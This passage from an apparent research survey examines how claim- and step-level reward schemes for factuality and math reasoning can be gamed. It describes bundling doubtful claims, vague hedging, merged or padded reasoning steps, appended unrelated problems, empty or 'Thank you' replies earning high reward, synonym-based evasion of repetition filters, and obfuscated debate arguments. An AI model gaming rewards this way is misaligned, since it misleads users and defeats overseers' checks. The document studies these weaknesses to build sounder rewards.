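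Checking whether the answer needs each claim could in principle catch trivial, repeated and off-topic claims together. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) builds a reward on this check for training with rubrics, where a grader compares an answer with a list of criteria and the reward usually measures how many it meets. The paper adds a precision term that requires each unit of the answer to be both necessary and correct. In its experiments, this balanced meeting the criteria and overall quality better than other rubric-based methods did. The rubric determines which units count as necessary, so someone has to write a good rubric for every question, and a correct and useful detail that it leaves out may look like padding.

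## Hiding risky claims in compound or vague sentences

Padding raises a score by adding safe claims. A policy can also keep its doubtful statements but *bundle* them, putting several assertions into one claim so that they share a single verdict. Bundling can raise a score in three ways, each of which depends on a different part of the pipeline.

Suppose an answer about the botanist Ilse Marrant contains six true claims, followed by this sentence:

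> The Ghent-born botanist Ilse Marrant catalogued the orchids of Java and won the Royal Garden Medal in 1951.

As before, the sources give Bruges as her birthplace and 1953 as the year of the medal. A decomposer that splits the sentence fully returns five claims, two of them false, and the whole answer scores 9/11, or 82 percent. Three other outcomes give a higher score:

- The decomposer keeps the sentence whole and the verifier rejects it. Two errors now count as one, and the answer scores 6/7, or 86 percent.
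- The decomposer keeps the sentence whole and the verifier, having found the orchids and the medal in its sources, accepts it. The answer scores 7/7.
- The decomposer returns only that she was a botanist, catalogued the orchids and won the medal. The birthplace and the year never reach the claim list, and the answer scores 9/9.

The first effect is the merging of false claims described earlier. It occurs even with a perfect verifier, but only if there are at least two errors. If only the year were wrong, full splitting would give 10/11 and a rejected compound 6/7, so bundling would lower the policy's score. The other two effects work with a single error, but only if the verifier or the decomposer makes a mistake.

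The first two effects also require the decomposer to leave the compound unsplit. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) had four language models split sentences, then used a grammatical parser to find claims that still joined several clauses. On Wikipedia and news sentences, 2 to 7 percent of the claims did. The parser ignores modifiers such as "Ghent-born" and dates at the end of a clause, and VeriScore deliberately keeps such details together, so claims with several checkable details must be much more common.

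### Verifiers that accept a claim on partial support

The most direct evidence on the second effect comes from scientific claims. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) start from the strict standard that a verifier should accept a claim only if the evidence supports every condition the claim asserts. They suspected that models instead check only the most salient condition, the one that a single piece of evidence addresses most directly.

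Existing benchmarks can't distinguish the two procedures. Their false claims usually change one prominent element of a true claim, such as a number or the direction of a trend, and the shortcut catches these changes as well as a full check does. Liu and colleagues therefore built *compositionally infeasible* claims, in which the evidence supports the most prominent condition but contradicts another. Finding the contradiction often requires combining several parts of the evidence.

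To make such a claim, the researchers took a true claim and its evidence and had GPT-5-mini build a graph with three layers. The bottom layer has five nodes, which hold facts read directly from the evidence. The middle layer has three nodes, each combining at least two of those facts, and the top layer has three more that draw conclusions from the middle layer. The researchers then corrupted one node in the upper two layers, for instance by overgeneralising or swapping the scope of a finding, and rewrote the claim to match, leaving all five basic facts true. After human annotators removed ambiguous and accidentally true claims, about 200 each remained from clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts.

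The table gives results on the clinical trial reports for five of the eight commercial models they tested, in percent.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Compositional false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 94.1 | 88.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 86.2 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 91.1 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1 | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 85.1 | 73.4 |

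All eight models did worse on the compositional claims from every source. The drops were 5 to 14 points on trial reports, 2 to 15 on tables and 5 to 27 on charts. The smallest drops are within the 3-point sampling uncertainty that Liu and colleagues report.

It is less clear that the shortcut explains the drops. Giving the models a list of the relevant basic facts did not consistently improve accuracy, but accuracy did improve when the list also explained how the facts combine. A judge also rated the models' written reasoning as more thorough on the compositional claims than on the ordinary ones. The models therefore seem more likely to be trying to check the whole claim and failing at the inference than stopping after the first condition. A policy would benefit from these errors in either case.

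Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to require support for every condition, and in one version to list the subclaims before judging them. The model then rejected more compositional claims, but also more true ones. Its results under the different prompts fell on a single trade-off curve, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a more cautious point on it.

*CREDENCE* compares compound and split claims in a more ordinary way. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model judged claims from five fact-checking datasets, first whole and then in parts. Tran and colleagues tried both their own splitting prompt and FActScore's. The figures are accuracy in percent.

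| Dataset | Whole claim | Split by CREDENCE | Split by FActScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| PubHealth (health news) | 68.8 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1 | 67.0 | 58.3 |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| CovidFact (Covid-19) | 69.1 | 71.2 | 49.4 |

FEVER's claims mostly make one assertion each, so splitting them helps little. The gain on SciFact is large, and Tran and colleagues illustrate it with two claims about a gene variant, APOE4. In both claims, the variant increases two substances in nerve cells, but in one this delays the degeneration of certain neurons and in the other it causes the degeneration. The model accepted both claims when it judged them whole, although they can't both be true. After splitting, it accepted the shared parts of both and rejected the last part of one.

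Partial support can't account for the whole 26-point gain, though the pair illustrates it well. By Tran and colleagues' count, only 12 percent of the SciFact claims join separate assertions with a conjunction. About two thirds of the claims are false, so a checker that rejected everything would score 66 percent, compared with 54 percent for checking whole claims. Any procedure that makes the model stricter would therefore help on this dataset. The paper also describes its rule for combining the verdicts both as a majority vote and as a rejection whenever one part fails. Under a majority vote, the split version of the APOE4 claim would have passed two to one.

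*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* lists accepting composite claims as a recurring error. In its example, a biography states that Frederick Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons, where he received three high honours in his postgraduate studies. The decomposer did not split this claim. The retrieved text said that Taylor was a fellow of the college and had received three high honours, and the verifier accepted the claim although nothing in it showed that he had studied there. The paper concedes that the human label, "not supported", is debatable.

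Splitting doesn't always expose the error either. Another biography said that the footballer Mauro Icardi was on loan from Paris Saint-Germain "and the Argentina national team". National teams can't loan out players, but the verifier accepted the second loan even after the decomposer had separated it from the first.

The same paper reports a much starker result for DyDecomp, an earlier system that divides an answer into fewer than two claims on average. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, DyDecomp correctly labelled 94 percent of the supported answers but only 8 percent of the unsupported ones. With the paper's own decomposer, which returned about 31 claims per answer, the figures were 61 and 50 percent. The two systems used different verifiers, so granularity may not explain all of the difference.

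### When bundling costs the policy

Some verifiers make the opposite error and reject a whole claim when one part lacks explicit support. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) describes a claim that a company's franchising revenue rose by 40.6 percent because it had more stores, despite inflation and intense competition from various sectors. The evidence confirmed the increase and mentioned inflation, but did not explicitly discuss that competition. One verifier, a 20-billion-parameter GPT model, rejected the whole claim, while other models accepted it based on the revenue figure.

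Saha and colleagues count the rejection as an error, because the benchmark labels the claim as supported. They instruct the agent that reaches the provisional verdict to treat the main point of a compound claim as decisive. That is reasonable for checking a company report, where nobody chose the wording to get past the checker. In a training reward, the same instruction would lead the verifier to overlook anything the policy attaches to a well-supported main point. Saha and colleagues give examples of both behaviours but no rates.

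Whether bundling pays therefore depends on how lenient the verifier is. Suppose a policy is certain of one fact and gives another a probability p of being true, and the rest of its long answer has a precision of P. Let a be the share of half-true compounds that the verifier accepts, and assume that it accepts everything true. As separate claims, the two facts add an expected 1 + p supported claims out of 2. As one claim, they add p + (1 − p)a out of 1. The compound gives the higher precision when

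a > (1 − P) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and P = 0.6, the verifier would have to accept more than 80 percent of half-true compounds for bundling to raise the score, and few verifiers accept that many. With P = 0.9, the threshold falls to 20 percent. In a very accurate answer, an exposed error lowers the score much more than the loss of one supported claim does, so the incentive to bundle grows as the policy improves.

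For comparison, Liu and colleagues' eight models accepted 11 to 27 percent of the compositional false claims about clinical trials and 12 to 49 percent of those about charts. A wrong year in a biography is probably easier to catch than these claims. The models also rejected 14 to 29 percent of the true claims about clinical trials. If longer true claims are more likely to be wrongly rejected, bundling has a disadvantage that the formula leaves out.

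### Vague and hedged wording

A policy with low confidence in the year of Marrant's medal can be vaguer instead of hiding the year in a compound sentence. It can write that she won the medal in the early 1950s, which is true and almost as useful. It can also write that she was widely honoured for her work. A decomposer that extracts only verifiable claims should skip that sentence, so it won't affect the answer's score.

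In the ten-claim answer used earlier, with six claims true and four false, replacing the false claims with phrases of this kind raises precision from 60 to 100 percent. Recall does not change, because the false claims never counted toward it, so F1@10 rises from 0.60 to 0.75. A vague sentence adds nothing to the claim count, so the policy gains by blurring the same claims it would gain by leaving out. But an answer full of vague sentences seems more complete to a reader than a short one, and might keep the approval of a judge who would mark down an obvious omission.

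The line between vague and verifiable claims is uncertain. The annotation guide in *Distill and Align Decomposition* lists "Tesla is very successful" as an unverifiable claim. But from a sentence about Lina Medina, the paper's decomposer extracted the claim that she lived "a relatively private life" after her son's birth, which is hardly more precise. It dropped the statement at the end of the same sentence that little else is known about her.

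Dropping such wording can still be the right choice for a metric, because the alternatives are worse. If the evaluator counts every unverifiable statement as unsupported, the graded model loses points for advice, opinions and admissions of ignorance, and a model trained on that score would learn to replace its hedges with flat assertions. If the evaluator counts these statements as supported, the model can raise its score by adding more of them. Leaving them out neither rewards nor penalizes the model, and a statement that nobody can check at least doesn't give the reader a specific false belief. When the score is used as a metric, the evaluator can also report how much of each answer produced no claims. A reward that ignores this figure doesn't penalize the model for being vague.

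Attribution causes a related problem. If the policy writes that some biographers believe Marrant was born in Ghent, the decomposer can keep the attribution or remove it. Removing it entirely would be unfair to a policy that expressed its doubt correctly. Tran and colleagues found that FActScore's prompt had turned a report of what people "said they thought" into a plain statement of their belief. They instruct the decomposer in their own prompt to preserve reporting verbs, which is more faithful. But then the claim is true if some biographers believe she was born in Ghent, even if she wasn't, so a policy could put "some believe" in front of any popular error.

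### Assertions that never reach the claim list

In an extraction gap, the third effect in the Marrant example, the decomposer misses an assertion even though it is specific. Tran and colleagues measured one kind of gap by listing the names, places, dates and numbers in each sentence and checking whether each appeared in at least one of the claims extracted from it. On Wikipedia sentences, all four decomposers kept more than 99 percent of these details. On news text, one kept 95 percent and the other three kept between 82 and 84 percent.

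They suggest that news packs more details into compressed sentences, and that dates, counts and the names of organisations are the most likely to disappear. The measure matches strings, so it also counts some harmless paraphrases as losses. Still, when they listed the missing items and had Gemini 2.5 Flash try again, the share it kept rose from 84 to 99.8 percent, so it could have included nearly all of the missing items the first time.

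A dropped detail is especially useful to a policy when the rest of the claim is kept. In one of Tran and colleagues' examples, a sentence about climate mentions a period of 1,000 years, but the claim extracted with FActScore's prompt omits the figure. If the figure had been wrong, the verifier could not have detected the error.

Checks of this kind catch only details that look like names or numbers. The sentence "After her dismissal from the herbarium, Marrant catalogued the orchids of Java" presupposes the dismissal, taking it for granted without stating it directly. If the decomposer returns only that Marrant catalogued the orchids of Java, every name is still there. A reader would nonetheless believe that a herbarium had dismissed her, a more damaging error than a wrong birthplace.

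Dense sentences can also lower the policy's score. *Distill and Align Decomposition* gives the example of a true sentence saying that Harrison Ford was born to "former radio actress Dorothy and advertising executive John William 'Christopher' Ford". The VeriScore prompt produced the claim that Ford's father was a former radio actress named Dorothy, and the system judged the sentence unsupported. Compressing sentences therefore raises the score when the decomposer drops a false detail and lowers it when the decomposer garbles a true one. Training would favour compression only if the gains outweighed the losses.

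### True claims that form a false whole

Finer splitting, which seems the obvious remedy for bundling, can hide a different kind of error. In Liu and colleagues' compositional claims, every basic fact is true, but the claim relates them incorrectly. If a decomposer returned only the basic facts, such a claim would get a perfect score.

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found this problem in biographies written by language models. They collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia, gave the models retrieved passages about those people, and asked for a biography. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but the Dick Hanley who died in 1970 was a different man, who was in American football. The verifier checks each claim separately and finds a Wikipedia page that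 supports it, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100 percent.

Their revised metric, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checks each group against the one Wikipedia page that fits it best. One biography of the historian John Hemming mixed in facts about two namesakes, and its score fell from 100 to 71 percent. With human annotators doing the grouping and checking, scores for Llama-2-13b-chat and another open model, Tulu, were 8 to 16 percent lower than under FActScore. These models mixed up the people in the retrieved text without being trained to exploit the metric, which suggests that a policy could easily find this exploit by chance.

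A text can mislead about the order of events as well as about whom it describes. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of 1,303 source texts from television and literature, each with a true summary and several false ones. In the paper's example, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts her going out with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

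The researchers made the false summaries by having GPT-4o-mini break each true summary into events, which they then shuffled. In the easiest set, 80 to 90 percent of event pairs are in the wrong order, compared with only 5 to 15 percent in the hardest. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the story one event at a time, presenting each as the next thing to happen. Human reviewers checked 200 false summaries and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the overall meaning.

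Zheng and colleagues measured how often an evaluator scores a true summary higher than a false one. Guessing gets 50 percent, and FActScore with GPT-4o-mini got 50.5. Methods that check one sentence at a time got 52 to 57 percent. GPT-4o-mini got 64.2 percent when it read the whole summary at once, the best result of any evaluator in the comparison. DoveScore, the metric the paper proposes, checks the order of events as well as each fact, and beats the earlier claim-level methods by more than 8 points. That would put it roughly level with GPT-4o-mini reading the whole summary, so neither approach detects these errors reliably.

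These summaries falsely state that one event followed another, but the claim list doesn't contain that assertion. In this respect MontageLie is another extraction gap, and a decomposer that also extracted claims about time and cause could close part of it. The decomposer in *Distill and Align Decomposition* lists such relations before it splits a sentence, but it works on one sentence at a time, and a misleading order can extend over a whole answer.

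In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) survey 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking up to August 2026 and find no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. They add that even a split that did preserve truth might not preserve what the text implies. For example, "Marrant was never convicted of theft" may be true, but it still suggests that someone accused her.

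### What training has been shown to do

The evidence so far comes from verifiers, decomposers and models that nobody had trained against the score. It shows that opportunities to game the score exist, but not whether a policy learns to use them. None of the studies in this section trained a model to write answers and then measured whether it bundled claims more often.

The nearest evidence is about decomposers. DyDecomp used reinforcement learning to learn when to split, with the verifier's confidence as the reward, and ended up hardly splitting at all. *Distill and Align Decomposition* trained its decomposer with several combinations of rewards. When the reward covered only the output format and how close the verifier came to the correct verdict, the average number of claims fell from 5.1 to 3.4 on one dataset and from 2.0 to 1.5 on another. Adding a checklist for claim quality, along with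 training on examples from a larger model, raised the averages to 5.2 and 2.4.

So a model that controls segmentation can learn to split text more coarsely when a verifier supplies the reward. But this decomposer was rewarded for correct verdicts, including correct rejections, so the reward didn't encourage it to hide errors. Accuracy improved on the dataset that resembled its training data. A policy rewarded for supported claims would have a different incentive, but in most set-ups it would have less control over segmentation.

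Published claim counts can't show whether a policy hides mistakes in compound or vague sentences. Chen and colleagues' precision-only reward, for example, more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but the policy could have made fewer mistakes, packed them into fewer claims, or phrased them too vaguely to extract. To tell these apart, researchers would have to count the assertions in each claim before and after training, and have people check the text that produced no claims. Firmer evidence comes from mathematics, where policies that mark off their own reasoning steps have merged whole solutions into a single step.

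## Training results when the model marks its own units

The clearest evidence that a policy will exploit control over segmentation comes from mathematical reasoning, where a process reward model grades each step of a solution and the policy decides where the steps begin and end.

### Needless sub-steps and one-step solutions

Rahman and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. They taught it to put each step inside a pair of tags by fine-tuning it on 113,000 problems with solutions that a larger model had tagged this way. They then trained it on 17,000 other problems with group relative policy optimisation, sampling 16 solutions per problem. Their process reward model, which had no access to the correct answers, wrote a short justification for each step, marked the step correct or incorrect, and then gave a verdict on the whole solution.

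They tried four ways of turning these judgements into a training signal. The simplest uses only the final verdict. Another adds the share of correct steps:

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

where n is the number of steps, k is the number marked correct, and y is 1 if the final verdict is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The ratio k/n is factual precision with steps in place of claims. Under this reward, solutions grew longer and longer as training went on. In one example, the task is to add up all the number bases above 9 in which "17" divides "97". After 80 training updates the policy solved it in 19 steps, and after 270 updates it took 39. The later solution has separate steps for announcing that it must understand the notation, for noting that 17 is a number in base b, and for noting that 97 is another. Both versions reach the right answer, 70.

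If the reward model marks w of a solution's n steps wrong, the first term equals 0.4 × (1 − w/n), so padding the solution with safe steps raises the reward whenever w is above zero. With two wrong steps, going from 19 steps to 39 adds only about 0.02. Padding can't lift a solution judged wrong above one judged right, because the first gets at most 0.4 and the second at least 0.6. But the training algorithm divides each solution's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. When all 16 solutions get the same verdict, their rewards differ only by the share of correct steps, and the division can turn a gap of 0.02 into a full-sized training signal. Padding was probably most effective on hard problems, where every attempt failed and there were wrong steps to dilute.

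A third reward, Global Step-Reward, had the opposite effect. It gives each step +1/K if it is correct and −1/K if it isn't, where K is the number of steps in the solution, and combines this with the final verdict. The trained policy put whole solutions inside a single pair of tags. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns 1/1, while each correct step in a longer solution earns less. That can't be the full explanation, since ten correct steps worth 1/10 each also add up to 1.

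The bias arises because the formula then subtracts the average step reward, taken over all steps of all solutions in the group, from each step's reward and adds up the remainders within each solution. Suppose a group contains two flawless solutions, one with ten steps and one with a single step. The eleven step rewards average 2/11, or 0.18. The single step is left with 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. Each of the ten steps is left with 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, which adds up to −0.82 over the solution. Training therefore discourages the ten-step solution, although it contains no mistakes.

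Putting everything in one step could also hide errors. The reward model still tried to split the block into implicit steps, but it usually marked the first piece correct, and the policy got full credit for the whole block. This resembles the verifiers that accept a compound claim because one part is supported, except that here training had led the policy to combine the parts.

The fourth method, Selective Advantage, takes its training signal from the final verdict rather than a count of steps, and cancels that signal on any step whose own verdict disagrees. This keeps training from discouraging correct steps in failed solutions or encouraging wrong steps in successful ones. Without a penalty on steps, solutions still grew throughout training, even more than under the first formula. Rahman and colleagues found that their reward model struggled with long solutions and marked few of their steps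 wrong. Since the method cancels the negative signal on every step marked correct in a failed solution, a long failure with few detected errors receives almost no penalty.

The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems: MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME).

| Training signal | Accuracy (%) | Steps per solution, if unpenalised |
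|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 29.7 | not reported |
| Final answer checked against the key | 38.0 | not reported |
| Final verdict only | 41.1 | not reported |
| 40% correct steps, 60% verdict | lowest of the four methods | steady growth |
| Global Step-Reward | 41.2 | collapse to one |
| Selective Advantage | 44.0 | steady growth |

The figures for the last two methods presumably include a step penalty, since the paper says the collapse and the growth happen without one. The paper gives neither a formula for the penalty nor the accuracy without it, so the size of its benefit is unknown. Selective Advantage's lead is modest. Each AIME year has 30 problems, and one problem is worth about 1.1 points of the average. For their headline result, Rahman and colleagues used the verdict-only reward, which does not directly reward the policy for changing the number of steps. The policy reached 47.4 percent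 across six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for training on known answers.

Even the verdict-only reward needed a rule about format. In early runs, the policy attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. In one solution, it got a question about speed wrong, multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, did the same again, and received the maximum reward. With step-by-step reward models, training rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Answering a question about Leon Wildes with facts about immigration law is a similar substitution. Rahman and colleagues stopped the policy from appending problems by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it. A rule this simple wouldn't work for a biography, which has no single place where the answer has to be.

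### Planning without solving, and the missing blank lines

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) ran into similar trouble in *Stop Summation* with a much less conspicuous marker, the blank line between steps. Their process reward model gives each step a positive or negative score. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus all later rewards, and they argue that this summation causes much of the reward hacking seen with process reward models.

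In one example, a model solves a problem about rotating a complex number in nine steps. The first three steps explain what needs to be done, and the other six carry it out with mistakes and reach a wrong answer. The nine scores still add up to +2.54. The first step is credited with the whole sum, while the fifth step, which contains the first error, gets −1.07. An update based on these numbers makes the model more likely to plan and less likely to work through the solution.

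With summed rewards, the policy learned to write plans without carrying them out. One answer has seven headed steps about which trigonometric identities to use but no calculations. A plan is hard to get wrong, so planning steps raise the sum just as truisms raise a sum over factual claims. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the average score on five benchmarks was around 30 percent, compared with 39.5 percent for the untrained model.

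Another failure came from the baseline, the amount subtracted from a reward to show whether it is better than usual. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions once for every step. If a solution has a total reward of R and n steps, and the average is b, it keeps

R − nb

When b is positive, the solution with the fewest steps wins among those with equal totals. The arithmetic and the result were the same as in Global Step-Reward. The policy stopped writing blank lines, so the reward model treated each solution as one step.

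One of these solutions tries to find the median of an isosceles triangle, but it places the corners so that two sides have the wrong length and gets √545 instead of 30. The text contains many separate calculations but no blank line. To remove the bias, Cheng and colleagues calculated the baseline from the maximum response length instead of the number of steps.

Their remedy for the summation problem is to judge a solution by its worst step. They replace each step reward rᵢ with

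rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

where T is a small positive number, 0.1 in the experiments. The exponentials put nearly all the weight on the lowest reward. After this change, the usual sum gives every step up to the worst one a credit close to the minimum, and later steps get almost none. Extra safe steps no longer add to the total. In the rotation example, every step now gets negative credit, and the fifth gets the most.

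The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column leaves out AMC23, a small set of competition problems on which one of the models did unusually well.

| Training signal | Average of five benchmarks (%) | Without AMC23 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Known answers only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Worst-step rewards only | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Worst-step rewards, plus known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

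Training with worst-step rewards worked about as well as training with rewards based on known answers, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in around 30 percent of the updates. Combining the two rewards appeared to add 4 points, but most of that came from AMC23, where the combined model scored 82.5 percent and the others scored 60. The combination also beat worst-step rewards alone on the two other base models, by 2 and 3 points.

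Taking the minimum lets the policy avoid a bad step by writing almost nothing, and the same weakness applies to factual claims. When Cheng and colleagues used only the process reward model, every run eventually failed this way, including the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run at update 270. The policy replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or gave an empty answer, and received high rewards. The reward model scores each step from the text before it, so it can't account for the missing solution. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

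That mixture also failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards. Long, repetitive solutions began to appear among those the answer checker marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates. They tried giving such solutions no reward, using a detector for repeated strings of text, but the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the detector missed. A filter that compares meanings, as Core does for factual claims, should be harder to evade this way.

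### LoVeC: confidence scores for the policy's own sentences

In factual text, the closest counterpart to tagged steps is the confidence score that LoVeC's policy writes after each sentence. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way, with a frozen copy of the model as the grader. If f is the grade and c the confidence, both rescaled from 0–10 to lie between 0 and 1, the loss for a sentence is

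−f log c − (1 − f) log(1 − c)

A smaller loss earns a larger reward, averaged over the sentences. The paper says it adds subordinate objectives, such as informativeness and format. In the published code, these are a heavy penalty for a missing or malformed score and a small bonus for correctness, with no separate term for informativeness.

On the code's scale, a completely true sentence with confidence 10 scores 33.1. A completely false one with confidence 0 scores nearly as much, 31.6, because the bonus for correctness is at most 1.5. A sentence graded 5 with confidence 5 scores only 27.7. The average reward at the end of training was 29.8, so the model could raise the score of a typical answer by adding either an obviously true sentence with confidence 10 or an obviously false one with confidence 0.

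The effect of bundling depends on how the checker grades mixed sentences. If it grades them by the share of facts that are true, a sentence combining one certain truth and one certain falsehood earns less reward than two separate sentences would. But the examples in the checker's prompt don't follow that rule. In one, a sentence correctly dates the Great Fire of London to 1666 but gets a 2 because it adds that the fire destroyed nearly half of the city's "modern skyscrapers". When one error lowers the grade that much, the policy can put several doubtful facts in a sentence, predict a poor grade and be rewarded for predicting it accurately.

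There is little sign that training led the model to game the scoring this way. When the trained model writes its own answers, its confidence scores are much more accurate than those of a model that only learned the format. The table gives the average squared error (Brier score) multiplied by 100, where lower is better.

| Training | WildHallu (varied topics) | Biographies | PopQA (varied entities) |
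|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 8.9 | 16.6 | 19.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Preference pairs | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10.3 |

Zhang and colleagues also looked for reward hacking. Answers averaged 134 words before training and 131 after reinforcement learning, and their factuality rose slightly, from 0.72 to 0.73. Vocabulary and the variety of sentence meanings hardly changed. A manual check of 100 outputs from each training method found no loops or fixed templates. But they did not report how many sentences the answers had or how many facts each sentence contained, and a policy could change where many sentences end without affecting the measures they did report.

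The preference-pair results are better evidence that the improvement is real. Both answers in a pair contain the same sentences and differ only in their confidence scores, so this method can't directly reward a convenient segmentation. It worked about as well as reinforcement learning, so better calibration doesn't require moving sentence boundaries, though the reinforcement-learning model may still have moved some. The training was also light, with one pass through the data and changes to less than 1 percent of the model's weights.

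### RLFH: a policy that decomposes and judges itself

In Wen and colleagues' method, RLFH (Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination), the policy breaks down and judges its own answers. When the policy split an answer into sentences before extracting statements, the statements were finer and it was easier to attach a reward to the right words.

The policy's own verdict on each statement determines its score, which is multiplied by a weight for how informative the statement is. For Qwen2.5-7B, a correct statement scores 0.45, an unverifiable one −1.0 and a wrong one −1.7. Ignoring the informativeness weight, a statement that is either right or wrong raises the expected score only if it is more than 79 percent likely to be right. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 0.2 for correct statements and −2.2 for wrong ones, the threshold is 92 percent.

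Penalties this heavy would push the policy towards silence, so each sentence also earns

1.2 × log(1 + G)

where G is the sum of its statements' informativeness weights, with a floor of −0.9. In the Qwen version, a statement that answers the question has a weight of 1.25 and a useless one has −0.2. Wen and colleagues added this term because the policy could otherwise refuse most questions or answer very briefly. It also discourages trivial padding, as long as the policy rates its own trivia honestly.

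But the logarithm applies to each sentence separately, so the reward still depends on where sentences end. Two statements with a weight of 1 each earn 1.32 together if they share a sentence and 1.66 if they are in separate sentences. The policy could raise its reward by writing one fact per sentence, without adding any facts.

Wen and colleagues tested the trained models by running FActScore with a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. The average score across three datasets rose from 63.8 to 66.8 percent for Qwen and from 63.9 to 68.6 percent for Llama.

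| Model | FActScore (%) | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 20.9 | 23.1 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with RLFH | 52.3 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with RLFH | 55.8 | 17.3 | 11.0 | 79 |

Because a different model extracted and checked these facts, the gains can't come from the policy grading its own answers leniently at test time. Incorrect facts also fell more than correct ones. However, both models answered fewer prompts, and FActScore excludes the ones they declined. Qwen in particular may have raised its average partly by declining prompts about the people it had the least information on.

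Replacing the self-judging policy with a fixed judge made little difference to the average score. Llama reached 68.6 percent as its own judge, 67.5 with a frozen copy of itself, and 67.9 with Qwen2.5-7B. But Llama's biographies contained far fewer correct facts with Qwen as the judge, 6.8 instead of 17.3. The judge splits answers into claims, verifies them and rates informativeness, so the comparison doesn't show which of the three jobs caused the difference.

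Wen and colleagues warn that a self-judging model might approve its own errors. They did not compare how the policy decomposed the same text before and after training, which would show whether its claim lists had become more favourable. They also trained for only about 78 batches (one pass through 10,000 questions in batches of 128), so their results are weak evidence about slow drift in either direction.

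### Debate: hiding one flaw among many subclaims

AI safety researchers have studied a related problem in theory. In *debate*, a proposed training method, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who wins. In the recursive version, which handles questions too complex for the judge, one debater breaks its case into subclaims, so the party being examined chooses the units. The opponent picks a subclaim to challenge, the debater breaks that one down further, and so on until they reach a point the judge can settle.

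*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims that are very hard to check. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false, and so that some subclaim is wrong, but be unable to find which one. In 2020, Barnes reported experiments in which this happened.

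Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 subclaims and only one of them is wrong. An opponent who has to guess which one will be right 1 percent of the time. Factual precision would be even more lenient because it averages over the subclaims. Even if a verifier found the error, the argument would still score 99 percent, although the whole conclusion depends on the wrong subclaim.

In the new protocol, a *prover* supplies the subclaims and an *estimator* assigns each one a probability. The prover must then identify a probability that is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator can win by assigning low probabilities, because the prover can't show which of them is wrong. An obscure decomposition now puts the prover, who chose it, at a disadvantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average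 against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation.

Some sound arguments also lose under this protocol. An honest prover is sure to win only if it can find a *stable* decomposition, in which small changes to the probabilities of subclaims don't have large effects on the conclusion. A chain of 100 independent subclaims is far from stable, because the probability that all of them are true is 0.37 if each has a probability of 0.99, but 0.90 if each has a probability of 0.999. The protocol rejects such arguments because it can't tell the sound ones from the unsound ones. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability, which had used conditional probabilities. These results are theorems about idealised debaters, and nobody has yet shown that a model trained with this protocol stops obfuscating.

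VeriScore already follows a similar principle in claim-level scoring by counting inconclusive claims as unsupported. But it applies the principle to one claim at a time, which doesn't help when every claim seems well supported and the error lies in how the claims fit together.

### From reasoning steps to factual claims

The arithmetic of averages and sums applies directly to claim-level scoring. The mathematics results show that a policy can learn through ordinary training to divide its output in ways that raise its score, even when only a blank line separates the units. They also show that a verifier can become less accurate as the policy changes the length of the text it reads, so accuracy measured before training may not last.

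The policy has less control over claim boundaries when a separate model extracts the claims, as in Chen and colleagues' set-up, because it has to find wordings that change where the extractor draws them. The training signal is weaker and noisier than when the policy places its own tags, so the same exploits should develop more slowly, if at all. LoVeC and RLFH give the policy more direct control, but neither paper reports the measurements that would show whether the exploits developed.

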